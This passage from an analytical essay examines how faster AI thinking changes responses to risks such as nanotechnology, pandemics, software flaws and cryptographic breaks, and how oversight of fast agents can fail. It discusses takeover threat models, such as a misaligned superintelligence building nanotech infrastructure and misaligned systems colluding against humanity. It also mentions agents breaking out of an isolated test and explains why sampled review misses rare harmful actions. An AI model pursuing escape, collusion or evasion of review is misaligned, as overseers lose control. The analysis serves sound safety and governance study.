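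The recombinant DNA case gives a rough idea of how much time AI advisers might save. If they had made the work after Asilomar ten times faster, it would have taken about seven weeks instead of 17 months. The whole process, starting from the first concerns in 1971, would have taken just under four years instead of five. The actual saving would probably have been smaller, because some of those 17 months went on meetings and waiting for comments. Advisers might have saved more time by recognising the problem earlier, but they could not have supplied the missing laboratory evidence or made the scientists at Asilomar unanimous.

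Advisers would also have more decisions to advise on. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect decisions that are hard to reverse to arrive in rapid succession. A government that once faced one such decision every five years would face one every six months if technology advanced ten times faster. Even excellent advice might only just keep it from falling further behind.

The nuclear arms race is the best reason to doubt that advice would be enough. As Bostrom points out, people predicted the race, and it happened anyway. Franck's group warned of it before anyone had tested a bomb. The American and Soviet governments already understood the danger, so a faster adviser would have helped mainly by finding an agreement that both would trust. That might be very valuable, but a government can also ask the adviser how to get ahead of its rival.

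### Several fast rivals

If several states or companies had fast AI systems, each could respond quickly to nanotechnology, but none could act for all of them. In 2002 Bostrom cited an argument that molecular manufacturing would create two kinds of instability, both worse than with nuclear weapons. These are arms-race instability, where each side does best by building more weapons whatever the other does, and crisis instability, where each side does best by striking first. Two evenly matched rivals might therefore keep building up their forces until a crisis turned into a war, even if they had a defence against terrorists.

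A small calculation shows why first strikes are tempting. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, winning a war v, and losing it 0. Let a be a side's chance of winning if it strikes first, b its chance if the other side does, and p the chance it gives to the other side striking soon. Striking is worth av on average, and waiting is worth (1 − p) + pbv. Striking is therefore better when

p > (1 − av) / (1 − bv)

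Suppose v is 0.8. If both sides have nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, hardly anyone wins, so a might be 10% and b 5%. A side would then have to be 96% sure of an attack before striking. If nanotechnology let the attacker disarm its rival, a might be 90% and b 10%, and a side would only have to be just over 30% sure. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a false alarm could start a war that neither side wanted. Each side knows the other is doing the same calculation, which makes both more suspicious.

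Speeding up both sides equally need not change a or b, since a faster defender can answer a faster attacker. But it leaves people less time to find out that an alarm was false, and it magnifies small leads. Yudkowsky imagines software copies of researchers running 10,000 times faster than people in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of his arguments with the economist Robin Hanson. One state gets an improvement that makes its copies 50% faster, 50 minutes before anyone else does. Those 50 minutes are nearly a year of work for the copies, which might be enough to find the next improvement.

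Yudkowsky thinks such races are unstable because fewer steps depend on outsiders. Today a laboratory that invents a better battery needs factories, suppliers and several years before the battery affects the balance of power. With nanofactories, a defence minister might have five minutes before a rival had put the battery into all its weapons. Sharing every improvement would help, but each side would have to trust that no partner was hiding a way to run its own researchers ten times faster.

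Yudkowsky also described a gentler possibility in which factories might make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, while many countries were at similar stages and nuclear missiles still deterred attacks. He found this believable mainly because designing and debugging the products would remain hard even after manufacturing became easy.

Hanson objected to treating the race as a war. He argued that people can describe any large technological change as a fight to the finish, and if one powerful group believes it, the others have to act as if it were true. In the calculation above, talk of inevitable war raises p. Most competition, he noted, takes place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely do losers much harm. Hanson also doubted that rivals would become self-sufficient, since groups that trade have usually been far more capable than groups that do not, and countries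 that need each other's parts have more to lose from attacking. These are good reasons to keep p low, but if nanotechnology did make first strikes so effective, peace would depend on p staying low in every crisis.

### A misaligned system

A misaligned superintelligence might use nanotechnology to stop depending on people. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that such a system would seek "rapid infrastructure", meaning tools for changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular machines would suit it because they work fast and can copy themselves using atoms, which are plentiful and standardized. His scheme, which uses mail-order proteins, might give the system its first machines within about a week, or about 19,000 years of thinking at a million times human speed. Once it had the machines, events would happen at its pace, and it might be too late to respond by the time people decided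 to act.

Such a system might be less likely than people to cause an accident with replicators, because almost any plan it had would fail if stray replicators consumed the materials or computers it needed. It would therefore have good reasons to build in safeguards, but these would not need to protect humans.

Yudkowsky thought the first AI system to cross some threshold of ability might determine everything that followed, which he called a first-mover effect. A hostile system could destroy humanity, while a friendly one could stop hostile systems from appearing. He compared this to humans and chimpanzees, whose abilities differed only a little at first. He said he could not calculate how likely a sharp jump in intelligence was, but argued that people should prepare for one because plans that assume slow growth would fail disastrously if it happened.

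The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, still holds much of this view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), last revised in December 2025, states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". As part of its argument, MIRI cites the ten-million-fold ratio in hardware speed, which is a poor guide to how fast a whole mind would run, and sees no reason for AI's speed advantage to disappear when its other abilities catch up with ours. But the argument requires only a system that is much more capable than people and has the wrong goals, and MIRI considers wrong goals very likely. It thinks sufficiently aggressive government action could still prevent extinction.

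Hanson doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world. According to a summary in his book with Yudkowsky, he put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Hanson's main reason was that most progress comes from many small innovations accumulated by a large community of builders and users. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and led a team that used its own tools to build better ones. The team was far ahead of its time, but it never became radically more productive than everyone else, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

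Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too little of the work. If a tool makes people 50% better at a task that accounts for 5% of their performance, they gain only 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the task accounts for half, they gain 25%. An AI system that improved its own thinking would be improving the largest part of the work.

Events since then have partly supported each of them. If METR is right that AI help has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, AI now speeds up much more of AI research than Engelbart's tools did. But large companies with worldwide suppliers built these systems, and Bostrom thought the leader in early 2026 was only a few months ahead. Hanson's doubt is strongest for a small project that starts with almost nothing. But if a leading company's systems ran 50 times faster than people, a three-month lead would give them more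 than 12 years of thinking.

Hanson's doubt that a single project would pull ahead is also weaker for states. In the discussion of *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and that four years would be a very long time for a system improving itself. According to the commenter, Hanson answered that the Manhattan Project was a wartime exception, and that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers had not worked for long. People may not be safe even if no single project pulls ahead. Yudkowsky suggested that several misaligned systems advancing together could reach an agreement that left humanity out.

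### The same goals at a higher speed

Suppose AI systems had the same goals as the governments and companies that used them, and differed from human staff only in being a hundred times faster. The AI Nanny would lose its appeal, because a system with one government's goals would favour that government. MIRI's argument would not apply either, since it depends on systems having goals of their own. The temptation to strike first would remain, because it requires only two sides that want to survive and do not trust each other. Almost everyone would still want to stop an accidental leak, so fast reactions would be useful for that whoever controlled the system.

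Even if nobody's goals change, AI could speed up the creation of mirror bacteria more than it speeds up agreement on how to regulate them. Glickstein's shortest estimate for creating them is ten years. If 80% of the remaining work is thinking and AI systems do it ten times faster, that falls to less than three. The recombinant DNA guidelines took five years, and would have taken nearly four even with the faster drafting. Scientists and governments would still have to settle the same disagreements about where research should stop, and someone might create the bacteria before they do.

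## Attack and defence when both are automated

Once someone has made a dangerous organism or machine, the harm it does depends on how fast it spreads and how fast defenders respond. Response time is the time defenders need to detect a threat, decide what to do, and build and deploy countermeasures. Faster thinking shortens some of these stages much more than others, and attackers may have fast AI systems too.

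### Where the time goes

Suppose replicators leak from a laboratory and defenders take 20 days to stop them. The figures below are invented to illustrate the kind of work each stage involves.

| Stage | Total | Thinking | Waiting and physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 days | 1 day working out what odd readings mean | 3 days until sensors can pick the replicators up |
| Decide | 5 days | 5 days weighing evidence and agreeing on a plan | None |
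| Build | 7 days | 2 days designing a countermeasure | 5 days making it |
| Deploy | 4 days | None | 4 days moving it into place |
| Total | 20 days | 8 days | 12 days |

A threat that doubles every τ days grows during a response time of D days by a factor of

2^(D/τ)

If the replicators double daily, a leak of one gram grows about a millionfold in 20 days, to a tonne. Without the five days of deliberation, it grows to only about 33 kilograms. If AI systems also did the rest of the thinking instantly, 12 days would remain and the replicators would weigh about four kilograms. To reduce that further, defenders would need better sensors, factories or transport.

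Saving five days still matters a lot, because defenders who took 20 days would need 32 times as many countermeasures to deal with the larger outbreak. But people can skip the deliberation only if they either let an AI system act without asking them or agree on a plan before anything leaks.

An attacker could also use fast thinking to design replicators that copy themselves more quickly. If they doubled every 18 hours instead of every 24, they would double 20 times in 15 days rather than 20 days, which would cancel the time defenders saved by deciding instantly.

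### Heat and warning time

Replicators cannot speed up without limit, because building things out of molecules releases heat. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, calculated how quickly they could consume the living world ("ecophagy"). If copying speed were the only limit, they might finish in about three hours. But at the energy use he thought likely, replicators working at that rate would heat the Earth's surface far above the boiling point of water.

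Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. He took 4°C as roughly the point at which people monitoring the climate would detect them immediately. Faster replicators would run hotter, so people would detect them sooner. Slower ones might escape thermal monitoring for years, but people could still find them by sampling soil, sea and air.

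The 4°C threshold is cautious, since climate scientists can measure much smaller changes. But a rise in the planet's temperature would come late in an outbreak. In one of Freitas's examples, heat begins to limit the replicators only when they weigh a total of about 50 million tonnes. Their last 17 doublings then take about seven months, which leaves time to save most of the planet, though a much smaller outbreak could already have destroyed a city. Freitas recommended using satellites to monitor continuously for local hot spots, which might reveal an outbreak earlier.

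One of his cases leaves far less time. Airborne replicators spread until they block out sunlight, going from 1% coverage, when instruments would first detect them, to full coverage in only about three and a half hours. They double about every 32 minutes, so a committee that took an hour to meet would face nearly four times as many. A sensor a million times more sensitive would add only about ten and a half hours of warning.

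In Freitas's proposed defence, tiny machines launched from about a million sites, roughly one for every town, would drag fine nets down through the air. Each sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day. An AI system could order the launch within seconds, but only if people had already built the machines and placed them at the sites.

Freitas thought prepared defenders would have the advantage while an attacker's replicators were still multiplying. Defenders could stockpile machines beforehand, and those machines would not have to copy themselves or hide while they fought. Disabling a complex machine also generally takes fewer resources than building one. But if the attacker's replicators stopped multiplying and turned to destruction, only the stockpile, of these advantages, would keep its full value.

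This sounds more hopeful than Bostrom's view that a replicator is considerably easier to develop than a shield, but both could be right. Freitas assumed that the defenders had equally advanced technology and had prepared, while Bostrom worried about the period of vulnerability before defences were ready. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Freitas wrote with Ralph Merkle, accepts that countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy. It opposes blocking research on molecular nanotechnology, arguing that a ban would fail and mainly slow responsible groups working on defences. In 2000, Freitas did want a narrower ban on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, but it would have left software simulations legal.

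### When more effort helps the defender

AI often gives both sides more of something they already had, such as drones or knowledge of software flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investment together. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, the increase helps the attacker at first, then helps the defender as investment keeps growing.

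For example, if a wall covers half a border, attackers can go around it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. Cost was a significant reason France never extended the Maginot Line, its chain of forts facing Germany, along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the German invasion of 1940 would have gone notably better for France if both sides had spent twice as much.

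Their cyberattack model is about zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities that the software's developers and users do not know about. Suppose that a program has N vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use the ones that the defender missed:

expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Neither A nor D can exceed N. For a program with 100 vulnerabilities, the formula gives these results:

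| Vulnerabilities each side finds | Zero-days left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

If each side starts by finding ten bugs, making both five times as productive raises the number the attacker can use from 9 to 25. Doubling their productivity again reduces it to zero. In the top row, where each side finds ten, the defender removes only one of the attacker's bugs. This also fits an argument that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who claimed that looking for bugs does defenders little good because they rarely find the ones attackers have found.

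In reality the two sides' discoveries may overlap more than this. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defenders. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe could not say which side automation would help in the short run. They expected it to favour defenders decisively in the long run if defenders could find most of the vulnerabilities in their systems faster than programmers added new ones. AI systems now write much new software, so finding vulnerabilities faster than they are added may be harder than it was in 2019.

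In some contests the defender never catches up. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a simple model of missiles fired at a ship:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles and D the number of interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Suppose P is 80% and Q is 100%. If ten missiles meet ten interceptors, two missiles hit the ship on average, and if a thousand meet a thousand, 200 do. The defender probably cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

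Defenders could block replicators with a barrier or chase them one by one. Freitas's nets would cover the whole atmosphere, much like a finished wall. If defenders had to chase replicators individually and often missed, more replicators would get through as both sides built more machines.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

Both attackers and defenders of software already have fast AI systems. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Many programs share the same libraries, so a single flaw can expose many products. By October, the company considered standard defences against cyberattack insufficient because AI could easily find and exploit bugs, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making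 formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

A logic bug makes a program break its own rules, often without crashing, for example by showing one customer another customer's invoices. Automated tools mostly look for crashes and similar failures, so they rarely find logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. This helps small organisations that cannot build elaborate tools, but attackers can use simple methods too.

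AI agents can also carry out attacks. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 during a test that was supposed to isolate them.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. AI can help write the fix quickly, but a hospital may need to check that it will not disrupt equipment, then wait for a safe time to switch the equipment off. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupt British hospitals. An attacker who could turn a fix into a working attack within a day would find many more users unprotected.

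Finding software flaws faster can leave users more exposed for a while. If developers publish fixes for five flaws a week and users take four weeks to install each one, about 20 known flaws remain unfixed on those users' machines at any time. If AI raises the rate to 50 a week and installation still takes four weeks, the number rises to 200. It falls when developers start to run out of flaws or users install fixes faster. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, so the model leaves out this delay.

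Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in largely digital areas, since both could move at the speed of AI systems. They add in a note that human organisational processes could still slow defenders. The delay is probably shortest for phones and web browsers, which can update themselves, and longest for old equipment in factories and hospitals.

### Proving that flaws are absent

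Defenders could stop patching a particular kind of flaw if they knew a program had none. Formal verification can establish this with a mathematical proof that the program always behaves as its specification requires. Writing these proofs used to be very slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

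The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether any make it fail. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would crash the program, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Testing could never show this, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

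The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Reading one line a second without a break would take more than five years, but nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI system try again. The checker is itself verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting through. An AI system that writes quickly but unreliably is much more useful here than in most work, because its mistakes waste little more than computing time.

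If a proof rules out a kind of flaw, attackers cannot find zero-days of that kind, however hard they search. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an article from the formal methods company Galois, argues that security may therefore no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability.

So far the guarantees are fairly narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points, where the tests feed data into the libraries, and assume a modelled Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use other processors, which run different machine code, so they would need new proofs.

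A program that never crashes can still have logic bugs. The project went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. Most programs have no such exact standard, so people would have to define correct behaviour before an AI system could prove that a program follows it. Users must also install the verified version, but they should then need fewer urgent patches.

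### Replacing encryption

A discovery in cryptography can weaken a whole family of systems at once, and engineers may have to replace them. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that has protected most internet traffic for decades, so engineers are moving to "post-quantum" systems. Many of these rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position seems to be very hard, even for a quantum computer.

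Anthropic shared new results about lattices with several cryptographers on 16 November 2026. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the results came from unreleased Claude models. Two weeks later the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the type used in the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The computation it needs grows quasi-polynomially, which is much slower than exponential growth once the problem is large enough.

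An attack can have this property and still be useless against the systems people use. Suppose, for illustration, that an old attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). When n is 256, the new attack takes 2^512 steps and the old one only 2^256. The two are roughly equal when n is 1,024. When n is 4,096, the new attack takes 2^1,728 steps and the old one takes 2^4,096, so the new attack is far better. Defenders who used larger keys to stay safe would gain much less security than they expected.

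According to CIRG, breaking today's standards with the new attack would take vastly more computation than with the best known attacks, which are already far from practical. Other results in the same release strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, so the research also helped defenders. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and it is unclear whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

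Experts assessed the results in two weeks, but replacing encryption takes years. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for post-quantum proposals in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. In 2022 the US government set a target of reducing the quantum risk to its own systems as far as feasible by 2035. Engineers have to find every place that uses the old encryption, including devices that nobody can update remotely.

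Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that a secret must stay secret, y the years needed to change the encryption, and z the years until somebody can break the present system. Defenders are already too late if

x + y > z

If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital takes eight years to change its encryption, some records will be exposed unless an attack that breaks the old encryption is at least 18 years away. Faster research could bring that attack forward, but it would speed up the replacement of equipment less, and the records would still need to stay private for ten years.

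CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move. CIRG also encouraged combining schemes based on different mathematics, and recommended designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. The last recommendation is probably the most useful in the long run, because it would also speed up the response to later discoveries.

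### Designing a vaccine and delivering it

Designing a vaccine can take a tiny fraction of the time needed to get it authorised. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about 11 months later. An AI system that designed it instantly would have shortened the wait by less than 1%.

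Much of the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing. Pfizer's main trial had about 43,000 volunteers, and its final analysis relied on 170 cases of COVID-19. Faster analysis would not have made those cases occur sooner. A larger trial might have reached the same number of cases earlier, but it would have required recruiting more people and making more doses.

US regulators could have moved faster on the Pfizer vaccine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key meeting took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. AI systems could check trial data overnight, but the regulator would also have to change its timetable. If an outbreak is doubling every week, acting three weeks sooner means facing one-eighth as many cases.

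After a vaccine is approved, most of the remaining work is physical. Chan and colleagues point out that viruses copy themselves and spread unaided, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to each person. Giving one dose to eight billion people in 100 days would mean 80 million injections a day. At five minutes each, that would take more than 800,000 people working eight hours a day, not counting the people who make or transport the vaccine.

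Defenders can do some of this work before an outbreak. They can build spare vaccine factories, stockpile masks and improve ventilation without knowing which disease is coming. They can also monitor sewage continuously and use AI systems to pick out unfamiliar genetic sequences as the data arrive. Detecting an outbreak a week earlier saves as much time as making the vaccine a week faster, and may be much cheaper.

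## Human oversight of systems that act faster than people

Defenders can save days by letting AI systems act without waiting for approval. The people in charge then need a way to notice and correct mistakes before they spread. The control gap is the difference between how fast a system changes and how fast its overseers can observe and correct it. Sandberg, who calls this a cybernetic gap, gives the example of an empire, which cannot hold together if a rebellious province can raise an army before troops arrive from the capital.

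He adds that a controller can suddenly become "worse than useless" when it loses track of what it regulates. A simple engineering model shows how this happens.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Suppose the water in a hotel shower takes 20 seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. A guest keeps turning the tap towards hot because the water still feels cold, gets scalded, and then turns it back too far.

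Let x be the error, meaning how far the system is from where it should be. Let k be how strongly the controller corrects the error, and τ the delay before a correction takes effect. The standard model is

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

The controller pushes against the error as it was τ seconds ago. To find the longest delay the system can tolerate, suppose the error swings back and forth at a constant size, so that x = cos(ωt). This fits the equation only if ω = k and each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so that ωτ = π/2. The limit is therefore kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die away when kτ is below this limit and grow when it is above.

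If the guest corrects a tenth of the error each second, k is 0.1 and the longest tolerable delay is just under 16 seconds. With a delay of 20 seconds, the swings nearly double in size every 75 seconds, whereas the water would have stayed slightly too cold if the guest had left the tap alone.

If the system runs 100 times faster, the controller has to correct errors 100 times faster to keep up, so k rises to 10 and the longest tolerable delay falls to 0.16 seconds. A person needs about a second to notice a problem and react. The controller could avoid wild swings by making gentler corrections, but each mistake would then last 100 times longer than it should at the system's new speed.

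Gentle corrections do not work if the error grows by itself, as a leak of replicators would. A controller that responds only to its latest reading can stabilise such a process only if the delay is shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. For something that doubles every ten minutes, the limit is about 14 minutes.

Real overseers can sometimes beat these limits by predicting what has happened since their last reading, or by preparing a response in advance. Sandberg similarly suggests that if AI systems improve too quickly for careful deliberation, people might still have time to start a plan they had already agreed on.

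### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

A person can approve each action before an AI system takes it, watch the system and interrupt it when necessary, or review its work afterwards. The first two arrangements are often called human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) also lists human "in command", which usually means that people decide whether, when and how to use the system.

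Requiring a person to approve each action can stop a harmful one before it happens, but it gives up most of the system's speed. Suppose an agent takes a minute to do each action and a person spends 30 seconds checking it, for a total of 90 seconds. If the agent becomes 100 times faster, each action takes 30.6 seconds including the check, nearly all of it spent waiting for the person. The whole job goes only about three times faster, so anyone in a hurry will want to remove the check.

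Under oversight by interruption, an agent works at full speed until somebody objects. If the agent takes one action a minute, a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to understand a problem can usually step in before the next action. At 100 actions a minute, the agent takes 50 more actions in that time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that users often cannot keep up when they watch an agent in real time. Agents' records are long and dense, and parts of them can change or disappear.

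Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards doesn't slow it down, but by then some damage may be irreversible. Reviews may also be too infrequent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that intermittent checks do not give regulators the tools to oversee agents and step in when necessary. They think the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act suit agents poorly, because people use agents to do work largely without human involvement.

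Any of these arrangements can be formally in place without giving anyone control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way of changing the outcome. Faster systems most directly threaten the time for assessment, but a reviewer with plenty of time still has no control if only another department can stop the system.

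### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to check an action. The agents take 60,000 actions an hour in total. Checking them all takes 500 hours of work, so the company needs 500 people reviewing at any moment. To cover nights and weekends with 40-hour weeks, it would have to employ about 2,100 reviewers. If the agents became ten times faster, it would need about 21,000.

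Checking a random 1% of the actions takes only five people working at any one time. Random checks work well for common problems but miss most rare ones. If the agents do something harmful n times, the chance of checking at least one of those actions is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Number of harmful actions | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 95% |

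If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the agents take about 14 harmful actions a day. The reviewers find one about once a week, by which time the agents have typically taken about 100. That may be acceptable if the harm is a badly worded email, but even one order for dangerous genetic material could be too many.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they check. But people who approve long runs of harmless requests tend to stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers also come to trust automated output too much and may gradually lose the skills to judge it. An organisation may not notice these problems until something goes wrong, because the approvals keep arriving on time.

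*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people more actions to check can make a system less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter ranks a day's actions by risk. The riskiest 100 include 80% of the harmful ones, and a careful reviewer recognises 90% of those, so the company stops 72% of all harmful actions. The riskiest 1,000 include 95% of the harmful ones, but a tired reviewer might recognise only half of those, so the company would stop less than 48%. The best number to send will depend on the reviewers and the work.

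Experienced users seem to adjust their oversight by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agents more often. They may have learned where to look, which would be a better use of their attention than approving every action, or they may be catching the obvious mistakes and missing the others. The number of interruptions alone doesn't show which.

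### The flash crash

Trading programs have acted faster than people for many years, and exchanges keep precise records of what they do. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 1,000 points, or 9%, mostly within minutes, and then regained most of the loss. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that US regulators traced the start of the fall to E-Mini futures, contracts that follow the prices of 500 large US companies.

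| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed traders, the fund and others sell, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
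| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:00 | Most of the disruption in ordinary shares is over |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When high-speed traders started selling to one another, the volume rose, so the program sold faster. But much of the new volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. In the 15 seconds before the pause, the high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program responded quickly to changes in volume, but volume was no longer a good measure of how many people wanted to buy.

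The same fund had once taken five hours to make a sale of similar size, partly by hand. This time the sale took about 20 minutes. People handling part of it might have stopped when prices collapsed. But the markets were already falling that day over fears about European debt, so the comparison cannot show how much of the damage came from speed. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

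The automatic pause worked well. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited it with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in saying so, but the regulators also found that the pause gave traders time to think again and programs time to reset. The exchange had chosen the rule beforehand, so nobody had to decide to stop the market. However, FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought a pause longer than five seconds might be necessary after major news.

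### Price swings too fast for people

The flash crash lasted long enough for people to watch it happen. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) examines much shorter price swings. A university press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), describes the proposed cause as "cyber mobs" of programs that start behaving alike.

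An earlier version of the study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counted swings in which a share price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. It found 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Two that it illustrates lasted 25 milliseconds.

The sizes of swings lasting more than a second followed a regular statistical pattern called a power law. The pattern broke down when the data included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or sudden rises shorter than about 950. The researchers compared these cutoffs to human reaction times. Even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, before starting to move a hand.

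Their explanation was that very fast programs have to be simple. In their model, a program that remembers only the last three price movements can use just 16 strategies. If there are many more programs than strategies, large groups will use the same one and buy or sell together. When 10,000 traders act independently, their orders mostly cancel out, and the typical imbalance between buy and sell orders is about 100. When they use the same few strategies, the imbalance grows in proportion to the number of traders and can reach thousands.

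Later research gives a simpler explanation for many of these swings. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the cases they studied. A large order can do this when few people are offering to trade at nearby prices. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, reached a similar conclusion from data on 100 heavily traded US shares. They counted 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, mostly just after the main trading session opened or closed, when fewer orders are waiting. A third of the 2021 swings happened on 28 January, during a burst of speculative buying.

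If these later studies are right, a person placing one large order could set off such a swing, so high-speed programs may cause fewer of them than Johnson's group thought. But nobody can step in during a swing that lasts 25 milliseconds, whatever started it. Slowing the programs down might prevent fewer swings than expected, and the exchange would still need automatic protection against the rest.

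### What circuit breakers catch and miss

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. The breakers covering the whole US market did not trigger during the flash crash of 6 May. Regulators then introduced breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. That rule would pause trading in a share that collapsed to a penny, as some did in the crash, but a swing of 0.8% is far too small to trigger it.

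Lowering the threshold would catch more swings, but it would also stop trading on ordinary busy days. Sandberg explains that a good breaker needs a signal that appears during every real problem, to avoid missing any, and at no other time, to avoid false alarms. Price and volume are sensible signals for a stock market, but they may miss slower changes, such as many investments starting to rise and fall together. He warns that a breaker can create a false sense of security because it stops only the events its designers described in advance.

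Choosing what should trigger a circuit breaker would be harder for AI agents than for financial markets. Market circuit breakers can use price, a single number that everyone agrees on. An agent researching a vaccine and an agent researching a pathogen may read the same papers and run the same programs for days, so a rule based on the number of actions or the amount of computing power would treat them alike.

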